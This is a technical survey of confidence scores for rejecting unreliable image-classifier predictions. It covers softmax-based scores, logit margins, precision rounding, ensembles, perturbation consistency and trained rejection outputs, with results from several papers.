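The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Logits of (9, 2, 1) and (1, −6, −7) both have gaps of 7 and 8, so both give an MSP of 0.999. If a logit measured how much evidence the network had found for a class, the first image would contain strong evidence for one class, and the second would contain little evidence for any of them. One might hope to see the second pattern for an image from an unseen class, such as a meerkat. Jaeger and colleagues cite Vaze and colleagues (2022) for the argument that the softmax cancels feature magnitudes that matter for recognising unseen classes.

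The overall level of the logits may not carry this meaning, however. Adding a constant to all the logits of an image leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and therefore the cross-entropy loss too. Ordinary training therefore doesn't reward a network for producing low logits when the evidence is weak, and any useful information in the level is a by-product. Some scores for recognising unseen classes, such as the largest raw logit, keep the level because it may be informative.

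Unseen classes cause a second problem. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, so they only compare those classes with each other. A classifier that gives "ape" and "bear" 50% each may have received an animal that looks like both, or a house number that looks like neither. A picture with no animal in it can even get a high probability for "bear" if it is slightly more bear-like than ape-like in the features the network uses. The sum constraint does not itself force the network to be confident, because with K classes MSP can be as low as 1/K, which is 0.001 for an ImageNet classifier.

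*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured maximum softmax probability (MSP) on several small image sets. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose classes it had never seen. MSP therefore falls for unseen classes, but the distributions overlap heavily. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 images.

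### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also prove that in a large family of networks, moving an input far enough from the training data makes MSP approach 1. The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

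z = Vx + a

Here x is the input, and V and a are a matrix and a vector that differ from region to region. Each row of V belongs to one class. The proof follows an input as it is multiplied by a growing factor α:

1. The point αx moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
2. Within that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the row for class k.
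3. If one class has the largest value of v_k · x, its gap to every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. Every term exp(−g_j) in the formula for MSP then shrinks to zero, and MSP approaches 1.

Suppose two classes have logits 0.5α and 0.2α + 1 in the outer region. The gap is 0.3α − 1, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.9997 at α = 30.

The theorem has four conditions. First, the logits must be a piecewise linear function of this kind. This includes networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or maximum pooling. A standard vision transformer does not meet this condition because its attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. Second, V must not have two identical rows in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. Third, the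 result holds for almost every direction x, and the exceptions have zero probability under any continuous distribution. Finally, the inputs must be unbounded.

The last condition matters most for images because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An image of a house number cannot be arbitrarily far from a photograph of a bear, so the theorem does not explain why a classifier is confident about the house number. The theorem applies more directly to inputs without such limits, such as a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit.

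Hein and colleagues tested the construction on random noise images. They scaled up each image's pixel values until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers projected them back into it, at least 98.7% still had an MSP above 0.95. High confidence on noise therefore also occurs within the valid pixel range, although no camera is likely to produce such images.

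A radial basis function network, by contrast, computes its logits from the distances to stored training points. The logits all approach zero far from the data, and Hein and colleagues prove that each of the K class probabilities then approaches 1/K. To reduce overconfidence in ReLU networks, they propose a training method called ACET, which adds noise images to the training set, searches near each one for the image on which the network is most confident, and trains the network towards equal probabilities there. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, ACET raised the AUROC for distinguishing between test images and house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 for CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to CIFAR-10, so training on noise did not help with near-OOD classes.

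### The ranking depends on the scale of the logits

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two predictions has the higher MSP:

| Logits | MSP | MSP after tripling the logits | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.995 | 2 |
| 1.5, 0, −10 | 0.818 | 0.989 | 1.5 |

The first prediction has two rival classes, each at a gap of 2. The second has one rival at a gap of 1.5 and another so far behind that its probability is negligible. At the original scale, the two rivals at 2 have more combined probability than the rival at 1.5. Tripling the gaps shrinks the terms for the rivals at 2 by a much larger factor, so the rival that was at 1.5 then has more probability than those two combined.

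Liang and colleagues prove that as the scale of the logits grows, the rankings by MSP, entropy and DOCTOR all approach the ranking by the gap between the two highest logits. As the scale approaches zero, MSP is approximately 1/K plus a small multiple of the difference between the highest logit and the average logit, so it ranks by that difference. They conclude that rescaling the logits alone could make a softmax score look better or worse, and that no scale between the extremes is the natural one.

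In their artificial problem with four classes, the risk-coverage curve moves as the scale changes from 0.1 to 4, while the accuracy stays the same. That problem does have a correct scale, however. The classes are normal distributions with a variance of 0.15 in each direction, so the true class probabilities are a softmax of the same logits multiplied by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. MSP is the optimal score at that scale. For a trained network, nobody knows the right scale, and one scale may not suit every image.

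Temperature scaling, a calibration method, divides all logits by a number T, which researchers usually choose to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. This can change the ranking of inputs by softmax confidence only if there are more than two classes, and even then the change is often slight.

Liang and colleagues avoid the choice by using the logits directly. Their confidence margin is the gap between the two highest logits:

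confidence margin = z_top − z_second

In the table it ranks the first prediction higher at both scales. The geometric margin first converts each logit into a distance in feature space. The logit of class k is w_k · f + b_k, where f is the feature vector, w_k the weight vector of the class and b_k a constant. Dividing the logit by the length of w_k gives the signed distance from f to the plane where that logit is zero. The geometric margin is the difference between the two largest distances. Researchers working with Yann LeCun were already using the confidence margin to reject handwritten digits around 1990.

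In the artificial problem, MSP mainly rejected points near the centre, where all four classes meet, whereas the geometric margin rejected points along the boundaries. At 80% coverage, the geometric margin accepted only points some distance from a boundary. The other scores accepted some points directly on a boundary, which a small shift could push to the wrong side.

For the main test, Liang and colleagues used EVA, an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 88.8%. They mixed the ordinary test images with corrupted copies, with images of unseen classes or with both. The next table gives the selective risk in percent, averaged over all coverages (the AURC) and over coverages up to 10%:

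| Test images | MSP, all coverages | Confidence margin, all coverages | MSP, up to 10% | Confidence margin, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.38 | 2.39 | 3.20 | 0.16 |
| With corrupted copies | 5.93 | 4.77 | 4.52 | 0.24 |
| With unseen classes | 12.6 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 1.04 |
| With both | 6.56 | 5.43 | 5.21 | 0.34 |

The margin's advantage is largest among the most confident predictions. When a quarter of the images came from unseen classes, an average of 13% of the predictions that MSP ranked highest were wrong, compared with 1% for the margin. This may be because images of unseen classes often have no logit clearly larger than the rest. The mixture of both shifts contains 19 corrupted copies of every ordinary image, so only 1.7% of its images are from unseen classes and the last row mostly reflects corruption.

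The margins did not help everywhere. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the AURC was 0.100 for the confidence margin and 0.101 for MSP, and MSP was better at coverages up to 10%. On Amazon reviews by new users, which a language model classified by rating, MSP was slightly better, with an AURC of 0.140 versus 0.142. The conclusion that the margins match or beat softmax scores on all the models tested is roughly right, but the large gains depend on the network.

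### When confident predictions round to 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a softmax probability close enough to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. When only one other class has a non-negligible probability, this happens at a logit gap of about 8 with 16-bit numbers, 17 with 32-bit numbers and 37 with 64-bit numbers. Two predictions with gaps of 20 and 30 therefore both get an MSP of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, although the second has a higher exact MSP.

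Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and saw MSP perform much worse. They then found that the usual 32-bit setting was affected as well. Their test computed MSP from the same classifiers at three precisions, on ordinary test images without shift:

| Network and dataset | Images with rounding errors at 32-bit | Failure AUROC, 16-bit | Failure AUROC, 32-bit | Failure AUROC, 64-bit |
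|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 0.693 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 53% | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Vision transformer, house numbers | 47% | 0.688 | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer, tissue scans | 15% | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

Rounding softmax confidence harms failure detection more for the vision transformer because it is more accurate and more confident. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 98.8% at every precision, but its area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) fell from 0.0035 to 0.00095 when precision rose from 32 to 64 bits. Rounding does no damage if nearly all the predictions left with equal confidence are correct, which would explain why results on the tissue scans were no worse at 32-bit precision.

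The effect is large enough to change comparisons between methods. A new score may appear to beat MSP on a vision transformer only because MSP was computed in 32-bit arithmetic. EVA is also a vision transformer, so rounding could account for some of the confidence margin's lead in the tests by Liang and colleagues, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Ties in random order would make the selective risk flat at low coverage, but for EVA on ordinary images MSP had a higher average risk up to 10% coverage than up to 50% (3.20% against 2.36%).

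Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Converting the probabilities after the softmax is too late, because the differences have already disappeared. One can also rank predictions by −ln Σ exp(−g_j), using the gaps g_j from the formula for MSP. In principle, this score gives exactly the same order as MSP, and it does not round to a fixed maximum.

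### Networks with a badly ordered softmax

Some accurate networks rank their own errors poorly even without rounding or distribution shift. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL, which an earlier comparison had found to be among the worst. With MSP, no threshold brought its selective risk below 5%, and at low coverage the risk rose as the system rejected more images. Its normalised AURC was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the much less accurate VGG16.

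They tried to repair the ranking by normalising the logits of each image. The procedure subtracts the average logit m from every logit, divides by a measure of how large the results are and uses the largest value as the confidence score:

score = (z_top − m) / (Σ |z_k − m|^p)^(1/p)

The number p controls how strongly large values dominate the denominator. Cattelan and Silva chose it by minimising AURC on 5,000 held-out images, tested on the other 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits. Fewer than 500 labelled images would have been enough to approach the best result. They kept MSP for networks where normalisation brought no appreciable gain.

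On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation lowered the normalised AURC from 0.44 to 0.17, and the system could then reach a 2% error rate at 55% coverage. Simpler changes achieved nearly as much:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP with a temperature chosen for cross-entropy | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP with a temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
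| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The logit gap, which is the confidence margin of Liang and colleagues, more than halves the normalised AURC on one network but worsens it on the other. Cattelan and Silva's results were similarly mixed. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved appreciably, and for the other 26 MSP was already as good as anything they tried. It therefore makes sense to decide whether to replace MSP separately for each network, using held-out images.

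Cattelan and Silva expected overconfidence to be the cause, but in their experiments the networks with a poor ranking tended to be underconfident, giving too much probability to classes that were not serious candidates. In a network with 1,000 classes, these small amounts add up. Suppose one image has 999 rivals, all at a gap of 8. Each adds only 0.0003 to the sum, but together they lower MSP to 0.75. A second image has one close rival at a gap of 1.5 and 998 others at a gap of 15, and its MSP is 0.82. MSP ranks the second image higher, although only that image has a close rival. A larger scale, the logit gap and normalisation can all correct this by giving the highest logits more influence, which is why they tend to help on the same networks.

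The cause of the underconfidence is less certain. Cattelan and Silva suspect training techniques that soften the labels. Label smoothing, for example, gives every wrong class a small target probability, and mixup blends two training images and their labels. Both are common in modern training, and earlier work found that they harm failure detection.

The repair carried over to covariate shift. Cattelan and Silva chose p on clean images only, then tested on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected by the original procedure. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with an accuracy of 80.8% on clean images, they measured the highest coverage at which the accepted predictions were still 80.8% correct:

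| Test images | Accuracy without rejection | Coverage with MSP | Coverage with tuned temperature | Coverage with normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, level 2 of 5 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |

The improvement is modest for this network, which still has to reject over 40% of the moderately corrupted images. Across all 84 classifiers, the gains on ImageNetV2 were similar to those on the original test set. The ranking was worse on ImageNetV2 for every classifier, by about as much as the loss of accuracy would predict. Every image in these tests belonged to a known class, so the results don't show that normalisation helps with unknown classes such as meerkats.

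### Directions that leave MSP unchanged

Shin and Kim (2026) raise a more recent objection to MSP in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, based on how MSP responds to small changes in the features. They consider ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features. At any given input, MSP changes fastest along one direction in this 768-dimensional space. A very small step at right angles to that direction leaves MSP unchanged to first order, so any change is negligible compared with the size of the step. There are 767 independent directions of this kind, which Shin and Kim call a "structural blind spot".

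The count is correct, but it holds for every differentiable function that returns one number, so it does not distinguish MSP from any other score. On a hillside, height changes fastest straight uphill and, to first order, not at all along the contour line. Even an ideal score, equal to the true probability that each prediction is correct, would be unchanged to first order in at least 767 directions at every input. So would a smooth combination of MSP with a second signal. The direction of fastest change also differs from input to input, and a larger move that starts along a contour may end at a very different MSP. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their statement is local and gives only a necessary condition. A useful second signal has to vary in directions in which MSP does not change. It must also be related to errors there, which only experiments can establish. Their method, CANARY, derives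 such a signal from the features.

When a classifier has few classes, its softmax probabilities discard much of the information in its features. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, and K classes have K − 1 independent differences. In a network with 768 features and 10 classes, the features can therefore move any distance along at least 759 independent directions without changing any softmax probability. With two classes, there are at least 767 such directions. If the features of a blurred bear image differ from those of a sharp one only in these directions, no score computed from the softmax can distinguish the two images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, more than the number of features, so the logits can preserve all of the feature information.

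Cattelan and Silva made a 2% error rate possible on EfficientNet-V2-XL by computing a different confidence score from the same logits. For networks like this one, Shin and Kim therefore go too far when they write that a score computed from the logits "cannot retroactively distinguish confident errors from correct predictions".

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

A temperature multiplies every gap between logits by the same number. Applying it before the softmax can prevent rounding, and choosing it by AURC can reduce the influence of many unimportant classes. A temperature chosen for calibration may leave most of that influence in place, as it did on EfficientNet-V2-XL. The confidence margin avoids both problems without tuning, though it ignores all classes below the second. Ignoring them did little harm on the networks of Liang and colleagues, but the lower classes can contain useful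 information, as they did on VGG16.

These methods all use only the differences between logits, so none of them restores the logits' overall level. They can improve the ranking of unseen classes when no logit is much larger than the rest, as EVA's results suggest, but not when an unfamiliar image produces one logit far larger than the others.

A fixed temperature also does not prevent extreme confidence far from the data. It divides the growth of the gaps between logits by a constant, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) still approaches 1, as Hein and colleagues point out. The confidence margin also grows without limit. With normalisation, the scaling factor α appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the score approaches a constant that depends only on the direction of the input. Distant inputs therefore do not automatically receive the highest score, but the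 constant may still be high.

With only two classes, such as "tumour" and "healthy", MSP, entropy, DOCTOR, the probability margin and the logit gap all rank images by the size of the gap between the two logits, and no temperature changes that order. The normalised score of Cattelan and Silva cannot rank images at all. Subtracting the average makes the two logits equal and opposite, so dividing by their size gives every image the same value. Apart from avoiding rounding, a two-class system can improve its ranking only by treating the two predicted classes differently or by using information from outside the softmax.

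## Uncertainty from repeated predictions and from training

The scores discussed so far come from a single prediction by a conventionally trained network. A rejection system can get more information by comparing several predictions for each image. Developers can also train the network to output its own rejection score or to rank its predictions better.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

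A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, combines several networks that do the same task:

1. Developers train M networks, often five, on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the training images in a different order.
2. Every network computes its own softmax probabilities for a new image.
3. The system averages these probabilities class by class and predicts the class with the highest average.
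4. The confidence score comes either from the average or from the amount of disagreement between the networks.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot rely on any single unit. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same image through the network many times (sometimes 100) and averages the softmax probabilities. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction is much slower. Because the passes share one set of weights, their predictions also tend to differ less than those of separately trained networks.

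Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, proposes taking repeated predictions from copies of the network saved at different points in one training run. His score measures how unstable the prediction is across these copies. He reports state-of-the-art selective classification with less compute than a deep ensemble needs. But copies saved late in one run cluster around a single solution, whereas separate runs usually reach different ones, so the saved copies may miss disagreements that a full ensemble would reveal.

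### Shared doubt and disagreement

An averaged prediction of 50% "ape" and 50% "bear" can arise in two ways. Every network may be unsure, or half of them may be sure of "ape" and the other half sure of "bear". Entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely, separates the two cases. For an ensemble:

predictive entropy = entropy of the averaged probabilities

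expected entropy = average of the members' own entropies

mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Expected entropy measures the doubt within each member, and mutual information measures the disagreement between members. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Here are three cases with two members and two classes:

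| Member 1 (ape, bear) | Member 2 (ape, bear) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | MSP of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.50 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.99 |

If the probabilities in the top row are accurate, the prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong, so rejecting it makes sense whenever the penalty for a rejection is less than half the penalty for an error. A rejection rule based on mutual information would accept it, because the members agree. Predictive entropy and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the average give low confidence to both the top and middle rows. They are therefore the more natural scores for failure detection, where an error counts the same whether it comes from an ambiguous image or from a lack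 of training data. Mutual information is better suited to finding unfamiliar images, if the members disagree about them.

An ensemble can also help a two-class system by changing how it ranks images by confidence, which rescaling a single network's logits never does. Suppose one member gives "ape" a probability of 0.9 for both a sharp image and a blurred one, and the other member gives 0.9 for the sharp image and 0.3 for the blurred one. The averages are 0.9 and 0.6, so the ensemble can rank the blurred image lower.

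### When members disagree under shift

All members learn from the same labels, so training pushes them towards the same answers on the training images, but it doesn't determine their answers on other images. One network may come to recognise apes mainly by their faces and another by their long arms. Both rules work on clear photographs, but the networks can disagree when heavy blur hides the face and leaves the arms visible. An unseen class should cause even more disagreement, because none of the training labels cover it.

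This mechanism fails when the members share a mistake. If most of the bears in the training set stood in snow, every network may learn to treat snow as evidence for "bear". A gorilla photographed in snow could then produce the result in the bottom row of the table, where both members are wrong with 99% confidence. Neither mutual information nor the averaged softmax would reveal the error. Adding members does not help either, because networks with the same design and training data tend to learn the same shortcut.

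The theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that the MSP of each ReLU network in an ensemble approaches 1 far from the data, so the averaged probability of a class approaches the share of members that predict it. In an ensemble of five, the average for "bear" approaches 0.6 if three members predict it and 1 if all five do. An ensemble therefore limits confidence far from the data only to the extent that its members predict different classes there.

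*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is the best-known early comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. Its tests included images with increasingly severe corruption. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and deep ensembles did best on most measures. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. The study relied mainly on calibration and proper scoring rules, which mix ranking with other properties, so it is only indirect evidence about rejection.

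Repeated predictions improve ranking only slightly on ordinary test images. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects results from earlier papers for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Failure AUROC was 0.912 for MSP, 0.922 for a deep ensemble and 0.907 for Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout's results varied so much between runs that its lower score means little. On CIFAR-100, dropout raised failure AUROC from 0.859 to 0.867. Repeated predictions can also make the classifier more accurate, but failure AUROC does not measure that improvement.

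In a more recent test, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) trained five final layers on one network's features to save computation. This raised failure AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854. The result is weak evidence about full ensembles, because the five layers receive identical features, which limits how much their predictions can differ. The images were also unshifted, so the test gives no reason to revise the findings of Ovadia and colleagues.

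### Agreement under small changes to the image

Perturbation consistency needs only one network. The system makes small changes to the image that should not affect its class, and checks whether the prediction survives. Kalita and Singh use six changes: a rotation by two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, weak noise, weak blur and JPEG compression. They compute two quantities:

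label stability = share of the changed images that keep the original prediction

confidence deviation = average absolute change in MSP

The consistency score is the average of label stability and 1 − confidence deviation. If five of six versions of a gorilla photograph keep the label "ape" and MSP changes by 0.04 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.96)/2 ≈ 0.90.

A prediction that flips under a tiny rotation seems fragile, but the ordinary logits may already reveal this. Kalita and Singh prove that a small gap between the top two logits is necessary for a flip. Let γ be that gap for the original image and Δ the vector of changes in the logits. For a flip, some other class must catch up with the predicted one:

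1. The other class starts at least γ behind, so its logit must gain at least γ on the predicted class's logit.
2. The gain is at most the absolute change in one logit plus the absolute change in the other.
3. The sum of two absolute changes is at most √2 times the length of the vector that contains them, so γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖.

For example, a prediction with a logit gap of 2 can flip only if the logits move by a distance of at least 1.41. Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on its logit gap, which the system has already computed, and on how the logits move.

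Consistency can therefore add information only through the movement of the logits. Kalita and Singh state that if images with the same original logits move in the same way on average whether the prediction is right or wrong (formally, if the movement is independent of correctness given the logits), then adding consistency cannot improve the ideal score computed from the original logits. This condition does not cover MSP, so when MSP ranks predictions badly, consistency could still correct some of its mistakes, even if a better formula applied to the same logits would do so too.

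To test the condition, they grouped images by logit gap and measured how well the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones within each group. Across 84 runs on ordinary images, the average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. The full comparison gave the result one would then expect:

| Networks, on ordinary test images | MSP | Logit gap | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
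|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new final layer | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Pretrained transformers with a new final layer | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

Label stability was almost no better than chance at detecting errors among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, where a second signal is most needed. Its failure AUROC on these predictions was 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit gap. The six extra predictions per image also made the system 8 to 15 times slower.

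Averaging the predictions worked better than checking whether they agreed. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mean confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image had a failure AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary MSP. In a separate set of 13 networks, however, averaging only matched MSP. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging can improve the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas agreement is a noisier measurement of information the logits already contain.

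Under covariate shift, the result depends on the corruption. Over all 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10, the consistency score was slightly worse than MSP, at 0.828 against 0.835, but on the four kinds of added noise it beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11. Noise made the networks very overconfident, with an average confidence 0.38 above their accuracy. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score that used only blurring reached 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. On these images, right and wrong predictions with the same logits change differently under blurring, so the condition for redundancy fails.

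Developers can rely on this signal only if they know what kind of shift to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. On noisy images, it gained 0.13 in failure AUROC when its training examples had the same corruption, 0.067 when they included other kinds of noise, and 0.002 when they included every family of corruption except noise. On blurred images, a model trained on every family except blur did worse than confidence alone by 0.046.

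Consistency also helped detect images that an attacker had altered to cause errors. With the smallest alterations, it separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. MSP's AUROC was 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack raises confidence in the wrong class. An attacker who also optimised for stability could evade the check, but then only 6% to 9% of the attacks changed the prediction. Consistency had no comparable advantage on unseen classes. For CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC for detecting house numbers as unseen was 0.841 with consistency and 0.890 with MSP.

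The inequality can also be used with less computation, without making altered copies of each new image. The developers measure how far the logits of a sample of unlabelled images move under the six changes and take the largest value of √2 × ‖Δ‖ for each image. They then set a cutoff that about 95% of these values stay below, and the system certifies any new image whose logit gap exceeds it. If the new images resemble the sample, the probability that an image is certified and its prediction still flips is at most 5%. In the experiments this probability was far lower, and the system certified 23% of images. The guarantee does not cover errors, although 98.9% of the certified predictions were correct. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the system certified less than 1%, so it would have had to reject nearly all of them.

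Predictions can be stable and wrong, just as ensemble members can share a mistake. Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from a training set. The resulting classifiers recognised only 9% of birds and cats, yet their predictions stayed the same for 82% of the slightly altered copies of these images. A classifier that has hardly learned a class can still assign its members to other classes fairly consistently.

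### Networks with a learned rejection score

Developers can also train a network to produce a confidence score instead of deriving it from several predictions. ConfidNet freezes the weights of a trained classifier and trains a second network to estimate, from the classifier's features, the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the softmax probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, MSP is 0.6, but the target for ConfidNet is 0.3. If the target exceeds 0.5, the prediction must be right, and if it is below 1/K, with K classes, the prediction must be wrong. The target has to be estimated because the true class of a new image is unknown.

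ConfidNet needs examples of errors to learn from, but Zhu and colleagues point out that modern networks often classify nearly all their training images correctly. A classifier that is 99.9% accurate on 50,000 training images makes only 50 errors, and the target is close to 1 for almost all the other images. Training ConfidNet on held-out images reduces the problem but requires setting labelled data aside. In the VGG-16 results that Zhu and colleagues collected, ConfidNet raised failure AUROC from 0.912 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.859 to 0.872 on CIFAR-100.

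SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, trains the classifier and the rejection score together for a chosen coverage. One output of the network gives the class probabilities, and another gives an acceptance value g between 0 and 1 for each image. The main part of the loss is

Σ g_i × loss_i / Σ g_i + λ × max(0, target coverage − average g)²

Here loss_i is the ordinary classification loss on image i, and λ sets the penalty for accepting too few images. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. Accepting all four gives an average loss of 0.65. Setting g to zero for the last image lowers the average to 0.2 with no penalty. A third output must classify every image, including the rejected ones, or the network would stop learning from difficult images.

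Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, adds a rejection class to the softmax. If r is its probability and y the true class, the loss is

−ln(p_y + r/o)

The payoff o is a number above 1 that developers choose. Probability assigned to the true class counts in full, and probability assigned to rejection counts for 1/o of its value, whichever class is true. The name comes from an analogy with betting, in which r is the money a gambler does not bet.

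If a network knew the probability q that its top class was correct, then with o = 1.25 the expected loss would be lowest at r = 1 for any q up to 0.8, at r = 0.5 for q = 0.9, and at r = 0.2 for q = 0.96. In general, the best r is 1 exactly when q is at most 1/o, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of c = 1 − 1/o, here 0.2. A real network has to infer q from training images with one label each. If it memorises those labels, every image seems safe to classify, and r carries little information about new images.

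Self-adaptive training, which Huang, Zhang and Zhang proposed in 2020, tries to avoid this by softening the labels of images on which the network remains unsure. It also uses a rejection class. Each training image has a target t for its labelled class, which starts at 1, and the loss is

−t × ln p_y − (1 − t) × ln r

After an initial period, each new target is a weighted average of the old target and the network's current probability for the labelled class. With a weight of 0.9 on the old target, a probability of 0.3 lowers an image's target from 1 to 0.93, and a second probability of 0.3 lowers it to 0.867. The loss is then lowest when the network puts 0.867 on the labelled class and 0.133 on rejection. Ambiguous and mislabelled images gradually get a high rejection probability, and the network no longer has to fit their labels exactly.

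*Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng et al., 2023) examines whether SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training succeed because of their learned rejection outputs. Feng and colleagues kept the trained networks but ranked predictions by the ordinary softmax score instead of the rejection output, which often improved the ranking. They concluded that these methods work mainly because their training produces a better classifier, and that the rejection output is usually not the best way to decide which predictions to reject.

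This makes sense for SelectiveNet, because its loss rewards a good division into accepted and rejected images at one target coverage but does little to make the network order the images correctly within each group. The finding also fits Rabanser and Papernot's argument that a classifier with more accurate class probabilities tends to have a better MSP ranking. Anyone who tests a network with a rejection output should also test its ordinary softmax score, which the network already computes.

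### Training that improves the softmax ranking

If the benefit comes from a better classifier, it may be simpler to look for training methods that improve the softmax ranking directly. Common training techniques can make this ranking much worse. Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing raised the AURC of ResNet110, a deep convolutional network, from 0.0095 to 0.0259 on CIFAR-10. They also found that failure AUROC could fall late in ordinary training while accuracy was still rising, so the most accurate checkpoint isn't necessarily the best one for rejection.

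Their remedy is to look for flat minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which the training loss is low, and it is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Zhu and colleagues reason that a correct prediction with a large lead over the other classes is hard to overturn by changing the weights, so a flat minimum should give correct predictions high confidence and errors lower confidence. They also derive a bound in which flatness limits the classifier's expected error. The bound does not cover the ranking of predictions, so the evidence for better rejection comes from the experiments.

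The method combines two existing techniques, sharpness-aware minimisation and stochastic weight averaging. At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This favours weights for which all nearby weights also give a low loss. Stochastic weight averaging then averages the weights from many points late in training. The result is a single network, so prediction is no slower than with standard training, although each training step needs two gradient computations.

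On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this raised the failure AUROC of ResNet110 from 0.901 to 0.941 and left its accuracy at about 94.3%. For covariate shift, Zhu and colleagues used 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also tested correctness ranking loss (CRL), which trains a network to be more confident on images that it has classified correctly more often during training. The table gives failure AUROC averaged over all 75 conditions, with MSP as the score:

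| Network | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary training | CRL | Flat minima | Corrupted CIFAR-100: ordinary training | CRL | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.799 | 0.826 | 0.852 | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| WideResNet | 0.833 | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.827 |
| DenseNet | 0.818 | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.793 |

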